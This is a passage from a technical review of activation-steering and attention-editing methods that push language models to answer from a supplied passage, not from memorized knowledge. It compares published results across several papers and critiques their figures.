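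The two rules give different layers for the models they share, 13 and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 and 16 in Mistral-7B. They could both still be right, because the two groups also used different vectors and edited different tokens. Layer numbers can also be off by one because, as their equations are written, Anand and colleagues edit the stream on entry to a layer and Lou and colleagues edit it on exit.

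*CoRect* (2026) offers another way to choose layers, based on the finding that MLP blocks in deep layers can override the passage with memorized answers. It locates these layers without knowing the correct answer, and recovers over 70% of those that ROME, a method for locating and editing stored facts, identifies as critical.

The best layer also depends on the behaviour. For stated confidence, Miao and Ungar steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24, far later than either layer used for context grounding. An edit to a token in the middle of the prompt works only up to a certain layer. When Zahedi and colleagues edited the country's token in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the edits stopped working after layer 21 or 22. By then, the model had already passed the relevant information to later tokens.

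### Choosing the tokens

Lou and colleagues edit only the last token of the prompt, while Anand and colleagues edit every token after the prompt. An edit at the last prompt token directly affects the first word of the answer. It affects later words only through attention to that position and through the words already written. Editing every generated token reapplies the edit at each step, which should help in long answers but also gives a harmful edit more chances to do damage.

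Anyone reproducing the second method should check at which token its edits start. The published rule edits positions after the last prompt token, which would leave the first word of the answer unsteered. But the first word changes from "Kevin" to "Brian" in the Starbucks example. Unless the answers were randomly sampled, the code probably edits the last prompt token too.

Miao and Ungar compared editing the last prompt token, every answer token, and both. Editing only the answer tokens gave the most stable results and slightly outperformed editing both. The outputs they tested were confidence ratings, though, so the result may not apply to answers drawn from a document.

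For knowledge conflicts, Lou and colleagues compared steering at the last token of the question with steering at the last token of the answer. When they steered toward the passage, editing the question token worked better in all four models, by margins from 1.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B to 11.5 in Qwen3-8B. When they steered toward memory, editing the answer token worked better in Llama and Mistral. They compared only single positions, so the results don't show whether one edit works better than an edit at every step.

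A vector that works at one token may also fail at another. Zahedi and colleagues tried two directions for the same word. One was the word's row in the unembedding matrix, and the other was an estimate of the change at a given layer that would most raise the word's final score. At the last token, the unembedding direction made the target word the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6–8 onward, while the estimated direction reached that rate only from layers 22–30 onward. At the country's token, the estimated direction worked better. At layer 20, swaps succeeded for 73% of pairs with the estimated direction and 2% with the unembedding direction. It is therefore worth testing whether a vector taken from the end of the prompt suits every token of the answer.

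### Choosing a component

One can also edit the output of an attention block, a single head or an MLP before it joins the stream. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, compared these options in Llama-2-7B, now an old model. They kept only questions where the model gave the stored answer in at least four of five samples. In their open-book test, the passage contradicts the stored answer and the model should follow the passage. They added five times the difference in means, either at the same places for every prompt (always on) or only where a detector predicted an ungrounded answer (gated).

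The table gives the share of outputs that contain the passage's answer but not the stored one. It also gives perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Component edited | Always on: passage's answer (%) | Always on: perplexity | Gated: passage's answer (%) | Gated: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 8.4 | – | – |
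| Attention blocks | 23.0 | 9.0 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Attention heads | 11.2 | 8.6 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| MLP blocks | 12.4 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 |
| Residual stream | 0.5 | 2,465.4 | 13.9 | 59.3 |

Simhi and colleagues recommend editing attention blocks, and gating any edit to the residual stream. Their always-on residual edit produced outputs such as "Hol Hol Hol Hol", but it added five times the difference in means at each of five layers. Anand and colleagues add twice the difference at one layer and get fluent text. The experiment by Simhi and colleagues therefore shows only that a very large residual edit breaks the model, as expected from the normalization example.

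The choice of component also matters less than it seems, because adding a vector to an attention block's output is the same as adding it to the stream just after the block. The vectors themselves differ, however. One block's output usually has a much smaller norm than the whole stream, as do differences between such outputs, so the same multiplier of 5 probably made a far smaller edit. A fair test would compare components using edits of equal norm.

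Lou and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of location by editing the stream either between the attention block and the MLP or after both. They conclude that the later point gives stronger control in both directions, but their numbers are mixed. For steering toward the passage, the later point did better in Qwen3-8B (56.0% against 51.1%) and Gemma-2-9B (65.4% against 53.2%), but worse in Llama-3.1-8B (55.5% against 59.7%) and Mistral-7B (60.2% against 71.1%).

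### Gating the edit

A gated edit multiplies the added vector by a number $g$ that depends on the prompt:

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v, \qquad g = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w^\top h_k + b > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation that the detector reads at layer $k$, $w$ and $b$ are the parameters of a trained linear probe, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The detector is meant to avoid editing prompts that don't need it.

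Some evidence suggests that a linear detector can work. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues found signals of a knowledge conflict in the middle layers (*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*), and Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear boundary separates conflicting from aligned states (*Beyond Black-Box Interventions*). But detecting a conflict is easier than predicting which source the model will follow, and a gate may need that prediction. Simhi and colleagues trained detectors that beat chance before the model answered, but reached 90% accuracy only when the input included the answer. The detectors also transferred poorly between the open-book and closed-book tests.

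A weak detector lets the edit raise perplexity on ordinary text. Wikipedia articles contain no question and no conflict, so a good gate should stay shut on them and leave perplexity near 8.4. The gated residual edit raised it to 59.3, so the gate must have opened often. The same design worked much better in the closed-book test, where wrong question-and-answer pairs at the start of the prompt made errors more likely. It raised the share of correct answers from 49.4% to 62.2%, the best result of any component, and perplexity reached only 8.5.

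A gated edit can also disrupt its own gate if the detector reads activations that the edit has already changed. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) avoids this by running the model twice, first without the edit to compute the gates and then with the edit applied. Placing the detector at a layer below the edit instead takes less compute, but the edit can still influence the detector through the words the model has already generated.

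Some newer methods learn the gate. *SHIFT* (2026), by Li, Huang and colleagues, attaches a small trainable module to a frozen model. The module regulates internal activations during generation, so the balance between retrieved text and stored knowledge can vary with the input. Because training replaces a hand-set threshold, the method falls somewhere between steering and fine-tuning. *SPARK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to set how much the MLP blocks contribute at each layer, on the view that they carry much of the stored knowledge. The paper notes that the learned policy depends on the conflicts and rewards constructed for training, a risk that any trained gate shares.

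### Choosing a strength

Anand and colleagues varied the multiplier in Llama-3.1-8B and counted an output as visibly looping when its score for immediate repetition of short phrases exceeded 5%. The last column of the table is 100 minus both answer rates, assuming that no output counts toward both.

| Multiplier | Context-answer rate (%) | Memory-answer rate (%) | Memorization ratio (%) | Visibly looping (%) | Neither answer (%) |
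|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 17.1 | 52.9 | 70.7 |

They chose a multiplier of 2, and the context-answer rate supports that. Choosing by memorization ratio would have led to 3, even though more outputs there gave neither answer. Counting loops would also have missed most of the damage at 3, where the context-answer rate fell by 13.5 points but only 4.2% of outputs looped. Truncation may explain part of that difference. For example, the answer to the Starbucks question at 3 was "Brian Nic", which doesn't loop but also doesn't match "Brian Niccol".

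The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the dataset behind these numbers. The table's caption and one appendix give NQ-Swap, with 737 held-out questions, while another appendix describes 1,000 questions from the single-step part of ConFiQA. The rates suggest ConFiQA, because the sweep starts at 36.1%, and elsewhere in the paper the unsteered model scores 35.3% on that part of ConFiQA and 55.5% on NQ-Swap. The paper's main test results also come from ConFiQA, so they are somewhat optimistic if the same questions were used to help choose the multiplier.

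A strength can also be a poor choice if it raises the context-answer rate but leaves far fewer valid outputs. Lou and colleagues report both figures for each strength they tested. On MacNoise, steering toward the passage at the chosen strength of −1.4 raised the context-answer rate from 27.3% to 43.8%, while valid outputs fell from 1,047 to 706. If the rates are shares of valid outputs, the number of answers that followed the passage rose only from about 286 to 309. A weaker strength of −1.0 had a slightly lower rate, 42.2%, but would have produced about 361 such answers. At −1.6, one step beyond the chosen strength, only 147 outputs were valid.

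Strength can also vary by question. Miao and Ungar first use a probe to estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, and use that estimate as the target for its stated confidence. On validation questions, they measure the average stated confidence at strengths from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.1, then use the resulting curve to find the strength that should produce the target. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. A version for context grounding would need a probe for how strongly the model favors its memory over the context on each question.

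### Choosing settings before the test

The following procedure guards against the problems above.

1. Split the data by question into a set for building the vector, a validation set and a test set, and keep rewordings of a question together. Lou and colleagues use a 70/15/15 split for NQ-Swap.
2. Before running anything, write down the score to maximize and the damage to tolerate. For example, maximize the context-answer rate, with no more than 1% of outputs looping and no rise in outputs with neither answer. Score generated text, and keep broken or empty outputs in the denominator. Simhi and colleagues selected settings by which answer the model ranked higher. On that measure the always-on residual edit scored 81.3%, the best in the open-book test, even though the model wrote the passage's answer 0.5% of the time.
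3. Express strength as a fraction of the average stream length at each layer, and search layers and strengths together on a coarse grid. The cosine rule can shorten the list of layers.
4. Search more finely around the best settings. Among those that the validation set can't tell apart, take the weakest, and reject any setting that collapses one step further on.
5. Check how much of the gain comes from picking a winner. Zahedi and colleagues chose the best layer on a random half of their data and scored it on the other half, over 20 random splits, and their success rates changed by at most 5 points.
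6. If the edit has a gate, choose its threshold on validation data that includes prompts with no conflict.
7. Record the vector, the layer and the exact point within it, the token rule, the strength, the gate, the prompt template and the decoding settings. Then run the test set once, with the unsteered model alongside, and don't change any of these settings after seeing the results.

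## Getting a language model to follow the text it is given

Steering competes with three other ways to make a language model follow a supplied passage: rewording the prompt, fine-tuning the model, and contrastive decoding, which changes how the model picks each token. The best-known form of contrastive decoding, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice per token, once with the passage $c$ and once with only the question $q$. If $\ell$ stands for the resulting token scores and $\beta$ for a chosen strength, the model picks its next token from

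$$\ell' = (1+\beta)\,\ell(c,q) - \beta\,\ell(q)$$

Context-aware decoding raises the probability of tokens that the passage makes more likely and lowers that of tokens the model favours without the passage. A later variant, COIECD, first checks for a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training, and intervenes only where it finds one.

### ContextFocus against its rivals

Anand and colleagues compared ContextFocus with all three alternatives on ConFiQA, using 1,500 questions from each of its three parts. The first part has one-step questions. The second has multi-step questions with one false fact in the passages, and the third has multi-step questions with several false facts, like the one about Bobby Moore.

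The fine-tuning method in the comparison was Context-DPO. The better prompt came from *Context-Faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023), which presents the passage as something Bob said, then asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The standard prompt only tells the model, in one sentence, to answer from the context. The table gives context-answer rates in percent.

| Model | Questions | Standard prompt | Opinion prompt | Steering | Steering + opinion prompt | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning + opinion prompt |
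|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One step | 35.3 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 58.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-step, one false fact | 30.2 | 36.9 | 54.5 | 48.9 | 57.5 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-step, several false facts | 12.5 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 59.1 |
| Mistral-7B | One step | 58.9 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Multi-step, one false fact | 29.3 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 51.4 | 42.2 | 57.3 |
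| Mistral-7B | Multi-step, several false facts | 19.7 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | One step | 47.3 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 74.7 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Multi-step, one false fact | 37.1 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 54.5 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Multi-step, several false facts | 28.8 | 50.6 | 40.9 | 53.4 | – | – |

On one-step questions, steering doubled the rate in Llama-3.1-8B, but the opinion prompt alone did just as well. Steering clearly beat the prompt only on multi-step questions in the 8B model. In Mistral-7B the two methods were within 2 points of each other, and in Llama-3.1-70B the prompt was 5 and 10 points ahead on multi-step questions. With 1,500 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

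The opinion prompt may work partly because it changes which answer is true. "Irish" is a false answer to a question about the official language of France, but it accurately reports what Bob said, so the model can follow the passage and still be truthful. Steering doesn't change the question, so a steered model that follows the passage gives a false answer.

Anand and colleagues conclude that steering and prompting combine well, which holds for Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-70B and one-step questions in Llama-3.1-8B. On the 8B model's multi-step questions, though, adding the prompt to steering lowered the share of answers that followed the given text from 54.5% to 48.9% in one comparison and from 53.3% to 48.6% in the other. The share of answers from memory hardly changed. Most of the lost answers became outputs that gave neither the text's answer nor the remembered one, and the share of these outputs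 rose from about 29% to 36% and from 36% to 41%. Raising the multiplier above 2 in the strength sweep had a similar effect. The prompt probably already moves the stream some way along the steering direction, so that adding the full vector overshoots. If so, a smaller multiplier should restore the gain, but the researchers kept it at 2 when combining the two methods.

Fine-tuning with the opinion prompt gave the highest rate in all six rows that include fine-tuning. With the standard prompt, steering beat fine-tuning in three of the six. Context-DPO had an advantage because its 13,500 training examples came from ConFiQA, while the steering vector came from NQ-Swap. COIECD barely helped Llama-3.1-8B with the standard prompt, reaching 35.5%, 34.1% and 14.8% on the three parts.

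In an appendix, Anand and colleagues rebuilt the vector from ConFiQA's own training questions to see how many examples it needs. The vector from 1,500 questions was nearly identical to the one from 13,500, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. But in Llama-3.1-8B these vectors produced context-answer rates of only about 55%, 44% and 26%, which is 11 to 28 points below the NQ-Swap vector. This is hard to explain, since one would expect examples from the benchmark itself to work at least as well. The paper gives no reason, but the layer, strength or prompt may have differed between the two experiments. The result suggests testing vectors from more than one dataset, because a vector that barely changes with more examples can still perform poorly.

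Steering is quick to set up. Building the vector from 1,500 examples took about 13 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, while fine-tuning with Context-DPO on 13,500 examples took 5.6 hours. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average answer took 1.25 seconds with steering, 1.91 without it and 5.00 with COIECD, which makes three passes per token. The steered answers took less time than the unsteered ones only because they were half as long (15.6 tokens against 31.2). Per token, the steered model was slower, at about 80 milliseconds against 61. In Mistral-7B, where steering shortened the answers only slightly, answers took about the same time with and without steering.

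In the published examples, the steered answers are shorter because they drop corrections such as "not John Williams". A shorter answer can also be better. Given a passage about the first Harry Potter book and a question about a prophecy in the fifth, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B retold the plot from memory. Steered with a multiplier of 1, it replied that the text does not mention the prophecy. Another passage correctly stated that *Oppenheimer* won Best Picture at the 2024 Oscars. The unsteered model replied that it had no information about the ceremony, and the steered model gave the passage's answer. Both cases are closer to real use than a passage with a false fact, but they are hand-picked, and the paper has no benchmark for either.

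### One direction across four models

Lou and colleagues used a single direction to steer Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B toward either the passage or memory. They counted a reply as following the passage only if it contained the passage's answer and not the one stored in the model's memory. On NQ-Swap, steering toward memory raised the memory-answer rate from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama, 46.5% to 54.6% in Qwen, 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma and 42.2% to 59.0% in Mistral.

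They also reran eight earlier methods. The next table shows the context-answer rate on NQ-Swap when steering toward the passage, for their own method and three of the reruns. The last column is the "knob" from *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, ICLR 2025). The stream's position along a single direction controls how far the model relies on its context.

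| Model | Unsteered | Lou and colleagues | ContextFocus (rerun) | SpARE (rerun) | Knob (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 | 55.5 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 | 56.0 | 42.3 | 54.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.6 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 68.3 | 60.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8 | 60.2 | 51.2 | 55.9 | 54.6 |

No method scored highest in every comparison. The paper bolds its own 55.5% for Llama as the best in its column, although ContextFocus scored higher, as did CSKS (57.2%), which steers with the help of proxy models. The new direction beat the older knob in all four models, by 3 to 10 points. However, one team produced both sets of scores, tuning its own method and rerunning the other, so the knob's designers might get better results from it.

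Adding evidence to the prompt can raise the rate of context-based answers more than steering does. In one test on Llama, Lou and colleagues raised the strength of the contextual evidence from 1 to 8, which seems to mean the number of passages or repetitions. Without steering, the context-answer rate rose from 49.4% to 73.5%, a gain four times as large as steering produced at evidence strength 1. At evidence strength 8, steering added only 1.3 points.

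Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. When Lou and colleagues split the NQ-Swap questions by difficulty, steering toward the passage gave rates of 56.2%, 57.3% and 74.3% on easy, medium and hard questions. All three exceed the 55.5% reported for the whole test set, which is impossible if the groups make up that set. On MacNoise, the main result for steering Llama toward the passage is 32.8%, but the comparison of contrast pairs gives 44.5%, possibly because it leaves out invalid outputs. The direction of the effects is consistent across tables, but differences of a few points between methods are not very reliable.

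### Why ContextFocus gains 20 points in one paper and 7 in another

Anand and colleagues reported that their method raised the context-answer rate of Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap from 55.5% to 75.4%. When Lou and colleagues reran the method on the same model and dataset, the rate rose from 49.4% to 56.8%. At least four differences between the experiments could contribute to the gap in results.

Lou and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly without the passage. Anand and colleagues describe no such filter, so their test probably included questions on which the model had no firm memory to overcome. Without steering, 33.7% of answers came from memory in the rerun and 22.8% in the original, which is consistent with this explanation.

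The prompts also differed. ContextFocus normally runs with an instruction to give a one-sentence answer based on the context, while Lou and colleagues supplied only the passage and the question. Without the instruction, the model's use of the passage depends more on the vector.

Reply length matters because of the scoring rule. In the rerun, replies could run to 200 tokens, and a reply that gave the passage's answer and then mentioned the stored one did not count. One reply in the paper, from a run with weak steering toward the passage, begins "Ukraine" and then adds a note about the borders of Kentucky, the passage's answer. It therefore falls into the "both" category. The original also used a strict rule that excludes replies denying the passage's answer, but its single-sentence replies left less room to add a second answer or take back the first.

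Finally, the rerun may have applied a weaker edit. Lou and colleagues do not report the layer, strength or tokens they used for ContextFocus. If they edited only the last prompt token, as in their own method, they added the vector once rather than at every generated token.

Running ContextFocus with both prompts and both scoring rules on the same questions would show which of these matters most. The gap between papers is even larger for SpARE, which gained 35 points in the original and 3.3 in the rerun, although the two papers also used different versions of Llama. A published gain therefore depends on the prompt, questions and scoring rule as well as the method, so ranking methods by gains from different papers is unreliable.

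### Transfer to other conflicts and tasks

A direction is more useful if it also works on data it wasn't built from. Lou and colleagues took the vector and strength from NQ-Swap and applied them unchanged to other datasets. On MacNoise, the NQ-Swap vector worked about as well as one built from MacNoise when steering toward the passage, at 34.1% against 32.8% in Llama, 43.0% against 40.6% in Gemma and 33.7% against 35.1% in Qwen.

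Elsewhere, transfer depended heavily on the model. On CounterFact, steering toward the passage raised the rate by 25.2 points in Gemma and 0.7 in Llama. On MemoTrap, the phrase-ending test, the gain was 3.9 points in Gemma and 23.3 in Llama. A vector learned from one-sentence false claims also worked on longer, more natural passages. Vectors learned on one kind of fact, such as citizenship, shifted answers about other kinds, such as religion or sport.

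The more ambitious test applied the NQ-Swap direction to seven benchmarks of practical tasks. In RGB and CRAG, the model receives retrieved documents. In LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval, it receives a long conversation history and a question about something said earlier. IFEval and FollowBench test whether it follows rules about format and content. Each cell gives the unsteered and steered scores.

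| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
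| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Every score rises, but RGB accounts for most of the large gains, and it closely resembles the data that produced the vector. Lou and colleagues used 100 RGB questions with deliberately false passages and scored the model on how often it repeated the false answer. In one case, steering changed the model's answer about who won the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, which counts as a success. So the 20-point gain in Llama means it repeated the false answer to 20 more questions.

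CRAG better represents ordinary retrieval because its passages are real web text that can be stale, noisy or only partly relevant. Gains there are 1.1 to 2.5 points. With 500 questions, a rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single CRAG gain is convincing. All four models improved, which is somewhat better evidence, although their results are not independent because they answered the same questions.

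The conversation tasks are the most interesting evidence because they contain little or no false information. In one LoCoMo question about where a speaker had gone diving, the unsteered model answered vaguely and the steered model named Phuket. Qwen gained 17.2 points on LoCoMo-Plus and Gemma gained 8.0. These results suggest the direction can help a model use what is in its prompt even when it has no competing answer in memory. On LongMemEval, though, the gains were small, and two of the scores the paper prints in bold are again not the highest. CK-PLUG, a decoding method, scored 46.8% against the bolded 45.4% in Llama and 44.1% against 43.8% in Qwen.

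It is unclear how the researchers chose the strength for these tasks and which sign convention they used. The appendix gives NQ-Swap validation as the source of the strength, but also reports that they ran all the strengths on the same task items. If they then picked the best strength for each task, the gains are inflated. The appendix also lists positive strengths for the improved answers, although the paper defines a positive strength as favouring memory. The sign was presumably reversed in these experiments, and is worth checking on a few examples before reusing the code.

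### Edits built from sparse-autoencoder features

ContextFocus and the direction of Lou and colleagues both start from prompts that differ in whether a passage is present. SpARE, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids that confound by using only prompts with a passage that conflicts with the model's memory. The researchers group the prompts by whether the model's reply followed the passage or came from memory. They run the stream at the last prompt token through an SAE and keep the features that are most informative about which group a prompt belongs to. Features that are more active when the model followed the passage go on a passage list, and the others go on a memory list.

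To steer toward the passage, SpARE adds the first kind of feature and removes the second:

$$h' = h + \alpha\sum_j \Big(\max(c_j - a_j,\,0) - \min(a_j,\,m_j)\Big) f_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the feature's activation on the current prompt and $f_j$ is its direction. For features on the passage list, $c_j$ is the average activation in the first group, and for features on the memory list, $m_j$ is the average in the second. Both are zero for all other features. Unlike a fixed vector, the edit depends on the prompt. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and a passage feature averages 5. If its current activation is 3, the edit adds 2, and if it is 6, the edit adds nothing. If a memory feature averages 4 but its current activation is 1, the edit subtracts only 1.

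Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE with three worked examples in each prompt to fix the answer format. On NQ-Swap, editing four layers of Llama-3-8B with SpARE raised its context-answer rate from 42.7% to 77.7%, compared with 65.7% for context-aware decoding and 51.9% for activation addition. Changing only the prompt, by using worked examples whose answers follow a conflicting passage, reached 73.4%, again close to the result from editing. On MacNoise, the same change of examples lowered the rate from 69.4% to 51.8%, while SpARE raised it to 92.2%. Steering toward memory was harder, and the rate of answers from memory on NQ-Swap rose from 26.6% to 47.5%.

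The edit seemed to need both removal and addition. With removal alone, the model never gave either answer, and with addition alone, it did worse than without steering. A version that ignored the current activations had almost no effect.

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that SpARE's lists include too many features. They amplified the passage features of Gemma-2-9B one at a time and found that, at layers 30 and 31, some single features changed more answers than SpARE's whole set did. Some of the most effective features had low mutual-information scores. A feature can also score high only because a stronger feature activates it, in which case editing it adds noise.

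Their remedy is to map how features influence one another:

1. In each of a range of layers, take the ten highest-scoring passage features.
2. Amplify each one separately on ten example questions and record, at that layer and every later one, the five features whose activation rises most.
3. Draw an arrow from the amplified feature to each of those five, and rank features by how many arrows point to them.
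4. Test the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 questions. The layer with the most effective feature becomes the key layer.
5. Steer with the top-ranked features in the key layer and the layers before it.

This leaves 8 to 15 features per model. The edit adds their directions at the last prompt token, each scaled to about 0.9 to 1.5 times the feature's largest observed activation. Building the map for Gemma took 3.9 hours on one GPU.

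Zhang and colleagues tested only questions where the model had first ignored the passage, so the success rate without steering was close to zero. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each method changed to the passage's answer.

| Method | NQ-Swap: Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap: Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap: Gemma-2-9B | MacNoise: Llama-3-8B | MacNoise: Llama-3.1-8B | MacNoise: Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
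| Worked examples | 22.8 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 8.2 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| SpARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| Key paths | 72.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 75.8 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18% over SpARE, the best earlier method. This matches the relative gain, since SpARE averages 56.7% and key paths 66.8%, a difference of about 10 points. Much of that difference comes from a gap of about 33 points in one column, Gemma on MacNoise, without which the average gain is 5.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's low score there to a poor choice of layers. They had taken its layers for Gemma from the original SpARE paper, so part of the gain may reflect tuning.

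Because the edits were tested only on questions where the model failed to follow the passage, the rates measure only how often an edit corrects such a failure. Calculating the overall context-answer rate would also require testing on questions where the model already followed the passage.

The transfer test is stronger evidence for small feature sets. Zhang and colleagues applied the features and strengths from NQ-Swap or MacNoise to FaithEval, a benchmark whose false passages are more elaborate than a swapped name. Key paths improved on the unsteered model in all six comparisons, by 6 to 13 points. SpARE did worse than no steering in five of the six, and in Llama-3.1-8B it cut accuracy from 48.0% to 13.1% or less. Those losses could come from excess features or from an edit too strong for the new prompts.

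The two papers also disagree about whether to remove features. Zhao and colleagues found that adding features without removing others did harm, while Zhang and colleagues found removal less effective and harder to control, and got better results without it. The results may differ because the two groups added different features. Adding a long list of features does harm if most of them are noise, but a few strong features may work without removing others.

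### Changing what attention writes into the stream

Zhang and colleagues also found that amplifying an effective feature in Gemma made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer's tokens in the passage. Two other 2026 methods act on attention directly. They increase what attention copies from the passage into the residual stream, rather than adding a fixed direction to the stream.

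An attention head gives each earlier token $i$ a raw score $s_i$ for how well it matches what the current position is looking for. The softmax function turns the scores into weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The head then sums the tokens' value vectors $v_i$ in those proportions, and the result, after one more matrix, goes into the residual stream. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Context Anchoring*, argue that heads often find the right part of the passage but that the signal they write is too weak beside what the MLP blocks add from memory. Their method enlarges the value vectors of passage tokens with high scores:

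$$o = \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i v_i, \qquad \lambda_i = 1 + \gamma\ln\!\big(1+e^{s_i}\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the method multiplies the value vector of a token with a score of 2 by 2.06, and that of a token with a score of −2 by 1.06. It needs no contrast set, trained direction or second pass.

Multiplying a value vector by $\lambda_i$ has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight $w_i$ by $\lambda_i$, so the method shifts attention toward high-scoring tokens and makes the effective weights total more than 1. The paper, however, describes the method as separating which tokens the model attends to from how strongly it copies them, because the weights $w_i$ themselves stay the same.

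A subtler problem is that the gain $\lambda_i$ depends on zero being a meaningful boundary between relevant and irrelevant tokens, which softmax does not require. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding 3 to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The paper's argument that the method must strengthen the signal relative to the noise rests on the assumption that irrelevant tokens usually have negative scores, and whether they do can differ between heads. Zhao, Gao and colleagues report that the method makes Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters more faithful to the passage than ordinary decoding does.

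*CoDA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) first chooses which layers to edit. At each layer, it estimates how closely a generated word matches the passage tokens it attends to, and how much the MLP block shifts the predicted next token. It then picks the layers where the balance of these two estimates differs most between hallucinated and factual words, so it needs labelled examples of both.

In the chosen layers, CoDA takes the passage tokens that receive the most attention as anchors. For every token $j$, it measures the average cosine similarity between that token's value vector and those of the anchors, and rescales the result to a number $S_j$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the token's attention weight by

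$$u_j = \alpha + (2-2\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(S_j-0.5)}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the lowest multiplier and $\tau$ sets how sharply it changes. A token halfway up the scale keeps its weight, tokens similar to the anchors gain up to nearly double, and dissimilar ones lose. The choice of anchors matters a great deal, because if the model attends mostly to the wrong sentence, CoDA strengthens that sentence.

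Shi and colleagues tested CoDA on CoFaithfulQA, which draws on six existing question-answering datasets. The table shows context recall, their measure of how well answers match the passage, for CoDA and some competing methods. DDR is another training method.

| Method | HotpotQA | NQ | NewsQA | SearchQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.3 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 66.8 | 77.9 | 61.8 |
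| Opinion prompt | 47.8 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 76.8 | 55.4 |
| COIECD | 62.5 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 63.6 |
| Context-DPO | 67.2 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 80.1 | 58.7 |
| DDR | 68.7 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 78.1 | 81.4 | 60.7 |
| CoDA | 73.1 | 63.1 | 68.6 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 63.1 |

CoDA scores 1.3 to 14.2 points higher than the unmodified model on all six datasets and beats all the other methods on four of them. The paper claims the lead on all six, but DDR is slightly ahead on NQ, and COIECD is slightly ahead on TriviaQA.

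The opinion prompt, which doubled the rate for Llama-3.1-8B on one-step ConFiQA questions, lowers recall on all six datasets here. Attributing a passage to Bob may help mainly when the passage is false. When it is true, there is no contradiction for the attribution to resolve, and the odd wording may only lower recall. We don't yet know whether the benefit of steering vectors depends as much on the passage being false. This comparison could have tested that, but none of the methods compared with CoDA adds a steering vector to the stream.

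## Getting a vision-language model to follow the image

A vision-language model describing a photograph may mention a cup that isn't there because "cup" is likely to follow the words it has already written. The edits that correct this are similar to those used for documents, but an image goes through more processing steps before it reaches the residual stream.

### How an image enters the stream

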